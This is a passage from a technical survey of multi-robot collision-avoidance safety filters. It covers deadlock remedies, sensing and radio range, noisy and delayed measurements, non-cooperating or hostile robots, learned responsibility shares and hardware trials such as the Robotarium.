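The weight can also be misleading in a larger team because it depends on an average over all the other robots. Suppose D is 1 m and one stationary robot is at that distance, while ten others are 10 m away. If the method uses h itself to measure closeness, the near robot contributes 0 to the average and each distant one contributes −99. The average is −90, which is close to the −99 for a robot with no others nearby. The weight could therefore stay near zero while two robots are stuck, although the proof assumes that a weight near zero means all the robots are far apart.

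In simulation, four robots had to swap places. They got stuck near the centre with the plain barrier program, but reached their goals with either the new method or the one by Reis and colleagues. The new method was faster. Four physical robots also completed the task with a fifth parked in the middle. A motion-capture system tracked and broadcast their positions.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also simulated teams of up to 12 robots, with ten trials for each team size. After 500 steps, the robots were closer to their goals on average than with the earlier method. But the average distance can be small even when a robot is stuck. If eleven robots have arrived and the twelfth is still 6 m away, the average is 0.5 m.

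### A yielding matrix for crossing corridors

Rostomyan and colleagues study robots that drive along fixed, straight corridors and can change only their speed. At most one robot at a time may be closer to the crossing than its own stopping distance plus a margin. A central controller receives every robot's state and chooses all the accelerations with one program.

That program weighs the nominal accelerations against preferences in a *yielding matrix*. The entry q₁₂ describes how robot 1 relates to robot 2, and q₂₁ describes the reverse. If q₁₂ is larger than q₂₁, the program favours more acceleration for robot 1, so robot 2 tends to give way. The preference affects how the program scores an action but does not impose a fixed order.

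They prove that the robots can't all be stationary with zero acceleration before the crossing, under two conditions. First, every nominal controller must output a positive acceleration when all the robots are stationary. Second, the matrix must favour one robot over every other. The stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so it hardly changes when a stationary robot starts to move. The barrier condition therefore doesn't stop any robot from accelerating at that moment, and the matrix ensures that the favoured robot does.

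This depends on a slack variable like the one in Autenrieb and Spiller's filter, and a larger safety margin has to make up for any violation. The margin must grow with the largest possible violation, which the designer has to calculate beforehand. In the simulations, the margin was 4 m for robots with a radius of 1 m.

The proof also covers less than "deadlock-free" suggests. It rules out all the robots being at rest at once, but not a livelock in which they repeatedly start and brake. Its definition of deadlock applies only until the first robot has cleared the crossing. With three robots, the remaining two also need unequal preferences, so in practice the designer has to rank the whole team.

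Rostomyan and colleagues simulated two robots that started at rest, each 30 m from the crossing. They crossed without colliding whichever robot was favoured, and swapping the matrix entries reversed their order. When the favoured robot broke down 10 m before the crossing, the other went first. Under a strict order, it would have had to wait for a robot that couldn't move. When the favoured robot broke down inside the crossing, the other stopped outside. That was the only safe choice, but the corridor stayed blocked.

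### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Scenario | Team size | Tie-break | Information exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning around each other (Grover and colleagues) | Swapping places in open space | Proof and tests for 2 and 3 | Agreed turning direction | A common start signal, unless all robots detect the deadlock together |
| Unequal speeds (Chandra and colleagues) | Doorways, hallways and intersections | Proof for 2, speed ratios by trial for 3 | Existing difference in speed | Bids in an auction if speeds are equal |
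| Rotated goals (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues) | Swapping places in open space | Up to 12 in simulation, 4 physical robots | Not starting in line, otherwise a set turning direction | Positions and velocities of all robots |
| Yielding matrix (Rostomyan and colleagues) | Crossing corridors | Proof for any number, 2 in simulation | Preferences set by the designer | All states, sent to a central controller |

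The tests of turning, rotated goals and the yielding matrix don't include the share of robots that arrived over many random starts, so they show that each method can resolve the deadlocks it was designed for, but not how often it fails in a crowd. Chandra and colleagues did compare success and collision rates, and report that their method was safer and more efficient than the alternatives. A fair ranking of all four methods would require testing them with the same team of robots in the same space, from starting positions that include exact ties, near ties and groups of more than three.

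## What must each robot sense and be told?

Most of the proofs above give every robot exact and current information about its neighbours. How much information that is depends on the filter:

| Filter | What the robot measures about a neighbour | What it is told or knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split for robots that set their velocity | Position | Minimum distance |
| Safety barrier certificates (Wang and colleagues) | Position and velocity | Acceleration limit, or a low estimate of it |
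| Capability-aware shares | Position, velocity and heading | Limits, and the velocity the neighbour's controller proposes |
| Adjustable shares (Tan and Dimarogonas) | Position | The neighbour's extra numbers, updated constantly |
| Backup-horizon CBF | Nothing, if the broadcasts arrive | State and route at every step, size and brakes beforehand |

Even velocity can be hard to measure. A laser scanner measures positions, so the robot has to estimate velocity from successive readings. If each reading can be 5 cm off and the readings are 0.1 s apart, the estimate can be wrong by 1 m/s. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but makes the estimate lag further behind the current velocity.

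Simulations avoid this problem because the program can read every velocity. For example, *Decentralized Safe Control for Multi-Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments with Limited Sensing* (Khan, Baranwal and Sukumar, 2024) limits how far each robot can sense, but gives it the exact state of every robot within that range and the rate at which that state is changing. In a simulation of 15 robots, each robot needed about 1 ms per step. The paper gives no safety proof.

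### How far must a robot see?

Two robots drive straight at each other at 1 m/s. Each can brake at 0.5 m/s², their centres must stay 1 m apart, and 0.2 s pass between detection and braking. They must detect each other early enough to have room for three things:

- **Minimum distance:** 1 m.
- **Braking:** each robot needs v²/(2a) = 1 m to stop, so the pair needs 2 m.
- **Delay:** the gap closes at 2 m/s for 0.2 s, which uses up 0.4 m.

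The sensor must therefore reach at least 3.4 m. If it reaches only 3 m, the robots are 2.6 m apart when they start to brake and 0.6 m apart when they stop. They cannot brake harder, so unless they have room to turn aside, they have no safe action left when they first detect each other.

A lower top speed solves the problem. With a range of 3 m, the speed v must satisfy 1 + 2(0.2v + v²) ≤ 3, which gives about 0.9 m/s. The robots must obey this limit even when no other robot is in range.

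The 3.4 m also assumes that the robots brake fully and immediately, so a filter that slows them gradually needs a longer range. A scanner that updates every 0.1 s can add another 0.2 m to the range needed.

A long range does not help if the sensor points the wrong way. A drone can fly in one direction while its camera faces another. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SEAMLiS*, present a filter for teams of such drones exploring unknown spaces. It requires that

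distance to unmapped space ≥ braking distance + distance flown while turning the camera.

Suppose a drone flies at 1 m/s, needs 1 m to stop and can turn its camera by 90° per second. If the point where its path enters unmapped space is 45° outside the camera's view, turning takes 0.5 s, so the drone must be at least 1.5 m from that point. While the drone is farther away than that, the camera can face wherever it would map the most new area. Otherwise, the filter turns the camera towards the direction of flight.

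Kim, Kumar and colleagues report no collisions in simulations or in flights with two small Crazyflie drones. The hidden obstacles were stationary, and the drones received each other's positions by message.

### Noisy measurements

A robot that measures a distance of 2 m to another robot may be closer than that. In *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019) assume that each position reading is wrong by no more than a known amount. The designer chooses a probability σ, such as 0.9, and the barrier condition for each pair of robots must hold with at least this probability at every step.

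The filter replaces the measured separation with a more conservative value, which the true separation exceeds with probability σ. It can still use a quadratic program.

Suppose two robots on a line measure a distance of 2 m, and each position can be up to 0.2 m off in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The true distance is then between 1.6 and 2.4 m, and there is a 90% chance that it is at least 1.78 m. With D = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, the limits on the closing speed are:

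| Distance the filter uses | Limit on closing speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m, the measured value | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.78 m, for σ = 0.9 | 0.61 m/s |
| 1.6 m, the worst case | 0.49 m/s |

The 90% applies to one pair at one step. If the errors at different steps are independent, the guaranteed probability over n steps is σⁿ. For σ = 0.9, this is 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. Real errors often aren't independent. For example, a satellite positioning error can last for many steps.

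The risk grows with the number of pairs in the team. Suppose twenty robots, which form 190 pairs, should complete 1,000 steps with a 99% probability that no condition fails. Adding up the risks, which does not require independence, gives each pair an allowed failure probability of about one in 19 million per step. In the example, the filter would have to use a distance only about 0.1 mm above the worst case. With bounded errors, a strong guarantee for a large team over a long run is therefore practically the same as planning for the worst case.

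Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for the whole run can be too conservative, and use the per-step version. These figures overstate the real risk, because a failed barrier condition need not cause a collision. The robots usually still have some clearance, and the next reading may be better.

No collisions occurred in 50 random trials with σ = 0.9, but that would not be very surprising even if one run in twenty ended in a collision on average. Eleven simulated drones with position errors of up to 0.2 m also formed letters in the air without colliding. When six simulated robots had to swap places, two collided under ordinary safety barrier certificates, which treated the noisy readings as exact, but none collided under the probabilistic version.

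### Barriers from raw sensor data

The filters above need software that turns sensor data into a list of robots and their positions. Chen and Chandra (2025), in *LIVEPOINT*, compute the barrier function directly from a *point cloud*, the set of surface points that a laser scanner or depth camera detects around the robot:

h = (distance to the nearest point)² − δ²,

where δ is the safety distance. The filter needs only one constraint, however many points the sensor returns, and it does not have to know which points belong to a robot or how big that robot is.

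But a single point cloud contains no velocities. Chen and Chandra's constraint includes only the robot's own motion, so it treats a moving neighbour as stationary. In the example with robots 2 m apart, each could then approach the other at 0.75 m/s, although that is the limit for their combined closing speed.

For robots that can change velocity instantly, this need not cause a collision. If both run the filter, h falls up to twice as fast as intended but still never reaches zero, and a smaller γ can compensate. It is more dangerous for robots with momentum, such as the quadrotors in *LIVEPOINT*, because both may start braking too late, as in the example of two filters that each assumed a parked neighbour.

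Basing the constraint on only the nearest point can also cause trouble in a narrow passage. As a robot steers away from one wall, the constraint does not account for the other wall until that wall becomes the nearer one, and then the constraint changes abruptly.

Chen and Chandra report no collisions or deadlocks in simulated doorways and intersections. They prevent deadlock by adjusting the robots' speeds, much as Chandra and colleagues do. This adjustment still requires the neighbour's position and velocity, which the robot must extract from successive scans or receive by message.

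### Limited radio range

Robots that exchange plans need to be in radio contact with every robot they might hit. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) derives the necessary radio range from how far the plans extend. Each robot plans a path that ends in a manoeuvre it can continue forever, such as flying in a circle. The whole path must stay within a distance R of the point where the robot made the plan.

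Suppose robot 1 is already following a plan when robot 2 makes a new one. The required range follows in three steps:

1. Both paths stay within R of their starting points, so the robots can come closer than D only if those points are less than 2R + D apart.
2. Robot 1 may have moved up to R from its starting point since it made its plan.
3. If a collision is possible, robot 1 must therefore be less than 3R + D away when robot 2 plans.

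A radio range of 3R + D is therefore enough. Robot 2 receives the plans of all robots within this range and adopts a new path only if that path keeps the minimum distance from theirs. If it finds no such path, it continues on its old one, which the other robots have already taken into account.

In the sensing example, a robot needs 1 m to stop, so R must be at least 1 m and the radio must reach at least 4 m. Without the 0.2 s delay, a sensor range of 3 m would be enough. The extra metre allows robots to plan at different times.

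Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles that drove at constant speed and could not stop. None came too close to another in five runs of each scenario. In the largest scenario, 97% reached their goals, and the rest got stuck in a crowded area. How much each vehicle must compute depends mainly on how many others are nearby. With 32 vehicles, each had an average of 4.7 neighbours when it planned, and planning took 1.4 ms.

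They also tested a planner without this rule in an empty space. With ten robots, its safety rate fell from 100% at a radio range of 10 to 87.5% at 2 and 62.5% at 1. The robots discovered each other too late, as in the 3 m sensor example. The planners also differ in other ways, so this test does not measure the effect of the rule alone.

The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two robots within range adopt new plans at the same moment. Otherwise, each robot could check its new path against the other's old one, and the new paths might cross. Studt and Schildbach's disc rule avoids this problem. Vielmetti and colleagues leave delayed and lost messages to future work.

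### Old and missing messages

*Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) reports a simulation in which messages arrived 0.1 to 0.5 s late. Under a filter whose barrier function changes with time, the average distance between robots fell to about 0.78 m, below the required minimum of 1 m. Inaccurate clocks also caused violations, because the barrier function depended on each robot's own clock. The paper's alternative barrier function does not depend on time and kept the robots safe despite the clock errors.

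A robot can allow for delay by working out where its neighbour might be by now. Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use the neighbour's last reported position and velocity to predict where it would be if it had not accelerated. If the report is τ seconds old and the neighbour can accelerate at up to a, it must be within

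½aτ²

of the predicted position. The filter treats a sphere of this radius as occupied and keeps the robot at least the safety distance outside it.

The robots can accelerate at 1.5 m/s², so the sphere's radius is 0.75 m after one second and 3 m after two. If it keeps growing, the filter may have no admissible action left. To prevent this, each robot estimates how uncertain its neighbours have become about its position and sends an update before the uncertainty grows too large.

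Each robot calculates a risk score from the size of the sphere and the distance and relative motion of the two robots, and sends a message when the score reaches 0.4 or after five seconds at the latest. With the paper's settings, two robots that stay 3 m apart would update each other about every 1.2 s, and two that stay 10 m apart would do so about every 2.8 s.

In simulations with 8 to 16 robots chasing moving targets, this rule needed 77.5% fewer messages than sending at fixed intervals or whenever a robot's own state had changed enough. The robots never collided under any of these rules, including one message per second, so the rule did not reduce collisions. The robots caught their targets about as quickly as before.

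The simulated network delivered every message. If a message were lost, the sphere would keep growing and still contain the neighbour, but the filter might run out of admissible actions. The proof assumes this never happens. It also assumes the robot still has enough room after each update, although the update may reveal that the neighbour has turned towards it.

In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026), robots estimate each other's states while disconnected. A robot reconnects when the possible estimation error approaches the limit its safety certificate allows. Connected neighbours disconnect together once the error is small enough.

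The calculation can also treat message loss as random. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) includes both delay and random message loss in the model used to find a barrier function. The resulting lower bound on the probability of staying safe depends on how unreliable the network is. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) treats the same combination for systems with polynomial equations of motion, a case it describes as previously unstudied. Both papers deal with a single controller connected to a machine over a network, and neither shows how the robots in a team could divide a collision constraint under these conditions.

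### Neighbours out of sight

Garg et al. and Cheng et al. both define a robot's neighbours as all robots within a fixed radius. But a wall or another robot can hide a neighbour within that radius. This may not matter if the hidden robot can send its position. Otherwise, the filter has to allow for a robot that might not be there.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single robot among moving obstacles. Its filter assumes that an obstacle could be anywhere in the hidden area and could come out at any speed up to a known maximum. The filter predicts a backup manoeuvre and checks it against a danger zone that grows with time. For example, if a robot needs two seconds to stop and an obstacle can move at 1 m/s, the zone grows by 2 m in every direction before the robot stops. The obstacle could keep coming after that, so the backup manoeuvre in the paper's tests steers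 away from the hidden area.

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the robot still has a valid backup manoeuvre each time new sensor data change the hidden area. This assumption can fail, for example when a moving obstacle suddenly blocks the view of a large area.

In simulation, a robot using OcclusionCBF had to visit a series of points in a square with 30 m sides. With the most obstacles, it succeeded in 86% of trials when it steered like a wheeled vehicle and 70% when it controlled its acceleration. OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate of the methods tested with strict constraints, but its failures show that the proof's conditions did not always hold in a crowd. In a test with two physical robots, a wall hid one robot as the other approached the crossing. With an ordinary CBF filter, the approaching robot reacted too late and the two collided. With OcclusionCBF, it steered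 away before the hidden robot appeared.

Robots can also try to avoid hidden neighbours by keeping each other in view. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) does this for a chain of robots. It notes that this is difficult near corners, where the edge of the visible area can move further than the robot. Its guarantee still assumes that each robot always has the exact current states of its neighbours in the chain.

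### When two robots disagree

Dividing a barrier condition between two robots works because both use the same h and the same line between their positions. If their estimates of either differ, each robot can satisfy its own part while the joint condition fails.

Suppose two robots drive north side by side at 1 m/s, exactly at the minimum distance of 1 m, so neither may move towards the other. Each receives the other's position 0.1 s late and therefore places it 0.1 m too far south. This tilts each robot's estimate of the line between them by almost 6°. Each robot's filter allows a velocity at right angles to its tilted line, although that velocity carries the robot towards its neighbour at 0.1 m/s. If both robots drive this way, the gap closes at 0.2 m/s.

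This happens because each robot combines its own current position with an old position of the other. If both robots instead used their positions from the same moment 0.1 s ago, they would get the same line despite the delay, and it would be the correct one, because they were side by side then too.

The robots may also calculate shares that don't add up to 100%. If robot i calculates that it must provide 30% of the separating acceleration and robot j calculates 60% for itself, neither provides the remaining 10%. Luo and colleagues likewise divide one cautious limit between two robots, and their proof requires both to start from the same limit.

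One remedy is for the robots to exchange time-stamped positions and calculate from the same data. This requires accurate clocks, and a lost message can make the robots disagree again.

Without messages, each robot can calculate its part for the worst case that its own readings allow. In the noise example, each would approach at no more than half of 0.49 m/s, which keeps their total speed within the true limit whatever the other robot measures. A 90% guarantee is weaker when the robots use separate readings, because each robot's part is small enough with 90% probability, but the chance that both are may be as low as 80%.

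A robot can also take full responsibility for avoiding the collision. The sphere that Book and Bradley use covers every position the neighbour could have reached since its last message, so the robots don't have to divide responsibility into shares that add up. But they need more space. One second after a message, each must stay an extra 0.75 m from the other's predicted position.

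## What if a neighbour does not run the same filter?

Splitting a barrier condition between two robots guarantees safety only if both keep to their shares. In the earlier velocity example, with D = 1 m and γ = 1 per second, two robots 2 m apart may close the gap at up to 0.75 m/s, and the equal split allows each 0.375 m/s. If robot j ignores its limit and drives toward robot i at 1 m/s, the gap can close at 1.375 m/s, nearly twice the joint limit, even if robot i keeps to its share.

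Robot i slows down as the gap shrinks and stops at 1 m, but robot j keeps coming. Once h is negative, robot i's half of the condition makes it retreat, but much too slowly. At a distance of 0.7 m, robot i is only required to retreat at 0.18 m/s.

The shares must add up to at least the whole condition. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this part of their definition in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*. They start from an equal split and adjust each agent's limit up or down. If robot j's limit rises by 0.2 m/s to 0.575 m/s, robot i's must fall by at least 0.2 m/s, to 0.175 m/s or less.

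### Taking full responsibility

A robot that can't count on its neighbour can satisfy the whole condition alone, by allowing for the neighbour's worst possible action. If robot j can drive at up to v_j, robot i may approach at no more than

γ(d² − D²)/(2d) − v_j,

where d is the distance between the centres. The first term is the joint limit. With v_j = 1 m/s, the limits are as follows, and a negative limit means that robot i must retreat:

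| Distance | Joint limit | Robot i, equal split | Robot i, full responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.88 m/s | 0.94 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| 2.41 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 m/s | −0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | −1.00 m/s |

At the minimum distance, robot i has to retreat as fast as robot j can drive. If robot i's top speed is only 0.8 m/s, it has no admissible action once the robots are closer than 1.22 m, and robot j will eventually get that close if it keeps pursuing.

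The robot also needs room to move away. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, show two arrangements in which nothing can guarantee a robot's safety. In one, hostile robots surround it, and in the other, they pin it against an obstacle.

For robots with momentum, acceleration matters too. The safe closing speed in Wang and colleagues' braking rule depends on a_i + a_j, because both robots brake. If robot j might accelerate towards robot i instead, the sum becomes a difference:

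closing speed ≤ √(2(a_i − a_j)(distance − D)).

With 1 m to spare, a Khepera and the Magellan can safely approach each other at up to 2.24 m/s if both will brake. If the Khepera must allow for a hostile Magellan, the limit falls to 1.73 m/s. If the Magellan must allow for a hostile Khepera, it has no safe closing speed, because its maximum acceleration is lower than the Khepera's.

A neighbour can cause a violation without being hostile. If the two robots are closing at 2.24 m/s and the Magellan's brakes fail, the Khepera needs 1.25 m to stop the gap from shrinking, 0.25 m more than it has.

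Extra starting distance can make up for weaker acceleration, but not for a lower top speed if the chase lasts long enough. Suppose both robots start at rest and have a top speed of 1 m/s, but the pursuer accelerates at 1 m/s² and the other robot at 0.5 m/s². The other robot loses 0.5 m of its lead while getting up to speed and nothing after that.

### Why the cautious robot always gives way

In the table, robot i may not come within 2.41 m of any robot that could drive at 1 m/s, even a parked one. A robot parked in the middle of a 4 m wide aisle therefore blocks robot i. Another robot can make robot i retreat by driving towards it, and two robots that follow this rule back away from each other. This fits the low arrival rates that Kim and colleagues measured under worst-case assumptions.

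A larger γ shrinks the zone. With γ = 10 per second, robot i does not have to retreat until its neighbour is about 1.1 m away. But it must then go from standing still to retreating at 1 m/s within the last 10 cm, which requires fast sensors and motors.

### Faulty and hostile robots

Usevitch and Panagou designed a filter for teams in which some robots try to break the safety condition. They assume that each hostile robot takes whichever physically possible action lowers the barrier function fastest, and they require the normal robots' combined actions to compensate. The guarantee holds for anything the hostile robots can physically do, so it also covers faulty robots.

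The condition includes a margin for disturbances and for the time between control steps, when every robot holds its action constant. The robots don't need synchronised clocks, but each normal robot broadcasts its current action, and the others use the latest value they have received.

The number of hostile robots the method can tolerate depends on how strongly each robot can affect the barrier function. If a robot's program has no solution, the robot takes the action that does most to raise that function. Usevitch and Panagou prove that this keeps the robots in the safe set if, near the set's edge, the normal robots' greatest possible effect on the function exceeds that of the hostile robots plus the margin. One fast attacker can therefore be worse than several slow ones. Adding normal robots doesn't necessarily help, because the distance between a robot and its pursuer depends only on those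 two.

The normal robots must know every robot's state and limits, and which robots are hostile. Usevitch and Panagou leave detecting the hostile ones to other work. A robot that can't tell which neighbours are hostile has to take full responsibility towards all of them. It could instead cooperate until it sees a neighbour exceed its share, but that may be too late, as the example of the failed brakes shows.

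They tested the filter in two simulations:

- Three wheeled robots followed a moving formation while two others chased them at up to half their top speed. The normal robots stayed safe. When the researchers removed the margin, the robots broke the safety condition.
- Four robots moved in three dimensions among ten obstacles, with four pursuers. The pursuers had three quarters of the normal robots' top speed and acceleration limit. The normal robots again stayed safe.

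The hostile robots were slower than the normal robots in both simulations, so neither simulation tested the hardest cases. The normal robots also had to use the fallback action at some steps. Usevitch and Panagou do not prove that a safe action always remains, and they call the general question open.

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reviews this method and its use against chasing robots. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) extends the theory to barrier functions whose value is a matrix instead of a number. The system is safe as long as none of the matrix's eigenvalues is negative. Such a function can express requirements that a single number represents poorly, such as meeting a set number of conditions from a longer list. The margin needed to cover the time between control steps is proportional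 to the length of the step, so a filter that runs twice as often needs half the margin.

### Shares set by social preference

Most people are not hostile, but they don't run a safety filter. Planning for their worst possible action is often impractical. On a two-lane road, for example, any oncoming car could swerve at the last moment, and no filter could prevent the crash. Cosner and colleagues write that worst-case assumptions often make a car overly cautious or leave its planner without a solution. Several researchers have therefore looked for shares that reflect how people behave.

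Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, borrow a measure from psychology, *social value orientation*, which describes how much a person weighs other people's interests against their own. Each robot i has a score θ_i, which is higher the more altruistic it is. For each pair, the method calculates

φ_i = 90° × θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j),

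and robot i's share of the permitted approach is cos²φ_i. With scores of 1 and 3, the angles are 22.5° and 67.5°, so the selfish robot gets 85% and the altruistic one 15%. In the 2 m example, their limits are 0.64 and 0.11 m/s. The two angles always add up to 90°, so the shares always add up to one. Two equally selfish robots get half each, just like two equally altruistic ones.

In one simulation, six robots swapped places across a circle, using a keep-right rule to get out of deadlock. With equal shares, they were deadlocked for 250 time steps and finished after 620. With selfish and altruistic robots in pairs, they were deadlocked for 133 steps and finished after 415. Lyu and colleagues report improvements of 46.8% in resolving deadlock and 33% in completion time. These percentages match this single pair of runs, although the researchers also ran five sets of random scores.

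Lyu and colleagues assigned the scores rather than measuring them in real people, and they leave how to choose them to future work. Their proof requires both robots to use the same two scores. If each robot uses the selfish robot's 85% share, their limits add up to 1.28 m/s instead of 0.75 m/s.

### Shares learned from human drivers

Cosner and colleagues estimate shares from recordings of real traffic. Their program searches for the smallest adjustments to an equal split that keep every recorded action within the driver's limit. If drivers in front often brake without regard to the car behind, while drivers behind keep plenty of distance, the program must loosen the limit for the car in front. Because the adjustments may not add up to less than zero, it must also tighten the limit for the car behind by at least as much.

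In practice, the program treats these requirements as penalties, so the learned shares can add up to slightly less than the whole condition in some situations, and the guarantee does not hold there. Behaviour is also ambiguous. A driver who slows down may be giving way or looking for a parking space, and Cosner and colleagues note that it is impossible to tell from the recording alone whether an agent wanted to act as it did or had to.

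Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from their desired action. They model the drivers as if one central filter chose both actions, with a weight on each driver's correction. A driver with a lower weight takes more responsibility. For example, if the desired approach speeds are 0.8 and 0.2 m/s, the limit on their sum is 0.75 m/s and the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the first driver slows by 0.2 m/s and the second by 0.05 m/s.

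To fit the weights, a program predicts both drivers' actions at each recorded moment and adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the real actions. A small neural network computes the weights from the cars' relative position and speed. It is built so that swapping the two cars also swaps their weights.

The program recovered the correct weights from artificial data for two and six agents. Remy and colleagues then applied it to recordings of pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. From the runs where a faster car overtook a slower one, the network learned to assign more responsibility to the slower car. It learned much the same from all the recordings, in which such overtaking was common.

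The method failed on runs where the cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other, and the network assigned both equal responsibility in every situation. The method also requires information about what each driver wanted to do. Remy and colleagues used a hand-written formula for this, so an error in the formula can look like a difference in responsibility. They judged the results by whether the weights looked plausible and did not report how well the weights predict the behaviour of new drivers.

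### Are learned shares obligations?

A share learned from behaviour describes what drivers usually do, not what they have agreed to do. Even if slower cars usually give way, the next one may not, and a filter that relies on it giving way is then unsafe. Learning from recordings can also reward pushy behaviour. In the lane swaps, the slower car gave way to the faster one although no rule required it.

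Remy and colleagues largely avoid this objection because they use the shares to analyse behaviour and accept that their model gives no safety guarantee. Cosner and colleagues propose their model for use in a safety filter, but their proof requires every agent to respect its share, which a human driver may not do.

One answer is to use the learned shares only for prediction and add a separate worst-case condition for safety. In the velocity example, a learned share might let a robot approach a person at 0.6 m/s from 2 m away. A worst-case condition that gives the robot full responsibility, with γ = 10, would allow 6.5 m/s at that distance, so it has no effect there. At about 1.1 m it stops the robot, and at shorter distances it makes the robot retreat, whatever the person was expected to do.

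This works only if the robot can retreat as fast as the person can approach. A car in traffic can't, so its worst-case condition has to exclude some possibilities, for example by assuming that oncoming cars stay in their lane. The car's safety still depends on how other people drive, but this assumption is much weaker than assuming they will give way.

### Robots with different filters

Two filters can each be correct and still fail together. In the earlier doorway example, if each agent's shield gives that agent right of way, both may go and collide. If each shield gives the other agent right of way, both wait forever.

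Even small differences between the robots' filters matter. Suppose two robots both use the equal split, but robot i's minimum distance is 1 m and robot j's is 0.8 m. If robot j keeps trying to drive forward, the distance settles at about 0.91 m, which is too close for robot i. Robot i therefore backs away at 5 cm/s, and robot j follows at the same speed. A robot may also enter one of Studt and Schildbach's reserved discs if its barrier filter doesn't account for them.

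Two filters are safe together if each one guarantees everything the other relies on. A filter that takes full responsibility relies only on its neighbour's physical limits, so it can be combined with any other filter, provided its own robot is agile enough and has room.

Even writing one condition for two different kinds of robot can be difficult. Kim and colleagues point out that robots with different dynamics may have no common pairwise barrier function in their original form, so they convert all five of their robot types to the same kind of acceleration model. Usevitch and Panagou's method doesn't cover teams that mix robots controlling their velocity with robots controlling their acceleration. Acceleration affects h one derivative later than velocity does, so the two kinds of action don't first appear in the same condition.

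Robots from different manufacturers would not need identical software, because safety depends on the actions and not on how a program calculates them. But they would need a shared protocol that fixes at least:

- the minimum distance and the points between which robots measure it
- the barrier condition and each robot's share of it, including who goes first in a tie
- the speed, acceleration and braking limits that each robot declares
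- how often robots update their actions, and how old a message may be
- what a robot does when it finds no admissible action

A robot would also need a way to recognise which neighbours follow the protocol, so that it can take full responsibility towards the rest.

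## How have these filters done on physical robots and vehicles?

Researchers have tested multi-robot safety filters on hardware far less than in simulation. Most trials involve two to five slow robots and a handful of runs. In the largest trial covered here, 22 small robots repeatedly swapped places across a circle (Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt, 2019, *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*).

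| Trial | Robots | Source of positions | Where the filter ran | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | 3 Khepera III, 1 Magellan Pro | Motion capture | Not stated | All four swapped places |
| Emam and colleagues, 2019 | 22 GRITSBots | Overhead tracking | One server | Distance rule broken for 138 s with an ordinary filter, 0 s with a more cautious one |
| Mestres and colleagues, 2024 | 3 Jackals | Sensors on each robot | On each robot | Completed the route in formation |
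| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 5 LIMO Pros | Not stated | Not stated | Described without figures |

Only the Jackal trial clearly tested a team without central equipment. The four robots tested by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues relied on motion capture, and the race cars tested by Ohnemus and colleagues relied on a central solver.

### Small teams

In the 2016 trial, three Kheperas, each 13 cm wide, and a 41 cm wide Magellan had to swap places along the diagonals of a rectangle. The filter did nothing until the robots got close. The Kheperas then turned aside while the Magellan kept going, as their shares required. Once the Magellan had slowed down, the Kheperas drove on to their goals. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for robots that can accelerate in any direction, which these wheeled robots cannot do. A conversion step translated the filter's output into wheel commands, and the safety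 proof does not cover the error this adds.

The Jackals located themselves with GPS, motion sensors and laser scanners, and did all their computing on board. They drove in a triangle past several cylinders in a 4 × 9 m area. Some sequences of waypoints led to deadlock near obstacles, so Mestres and colleagues picked waypoints that straight, obstacle-free lines could connect, and tuned the filter to favour turning over slowing down. The trial therefore supports the message exchange and the onboard computing, but the researchers had solved part of the deadlock problem in advance.

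For the 2026 trial, Kim and colleagues used five robots of the same model and configured each to move like one of the five types in their simulations. The robots started in a symmetrical arrangement with goals on opposite sides. The more manoeuvrable ones made larger detours around the others, as they should under capability-aware shares. Kim and colleagues don't report the number or length of the runs, or how close the robots came to one another.

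The robots' top speed was 0.3 m/s, compared with 1 m/s in the simulations. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same braking strength they needed only 9% of the simulated stopping distance. Late braking and crowding caused most of the problems in simulation, but they matter much less at this speed.

Zhang, So and colleagues flew a swarm of small drones with their learned graph CBF controllers. The drones swapped places and docked on a moving target without colliding. Drones of this size are too light to carry laser scanners like those in the simulations, so the flights tested the control more than the sensing.

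### The Robotarium

The longest-running case is the Robotarium at Georgia Tech, the shared laboratory mentioned earlier, whose barrier filter protects the robots from users' programs.

Georgia Tech announced the opening of the Robotarium, with nearly 100 robots, on 22 August 2017. By 2019, according to Emam and colleagues, hundreds of people had used it for thousands of experiments.

The Robotarium runs its safety filter centrally. *The Robotarium* describes the 2016 prototype, in which an overhead webcam tracked a marker on each robot about 30 times per second. The user's program ran on a server, where the filter corrected the program's commands before sending them to the robots over Wi-Fi. The robots had no distance sensors. The Robotarium's record is therefore evidence about a central filter with external tracking, even when a user tests a decentralised algorithm.

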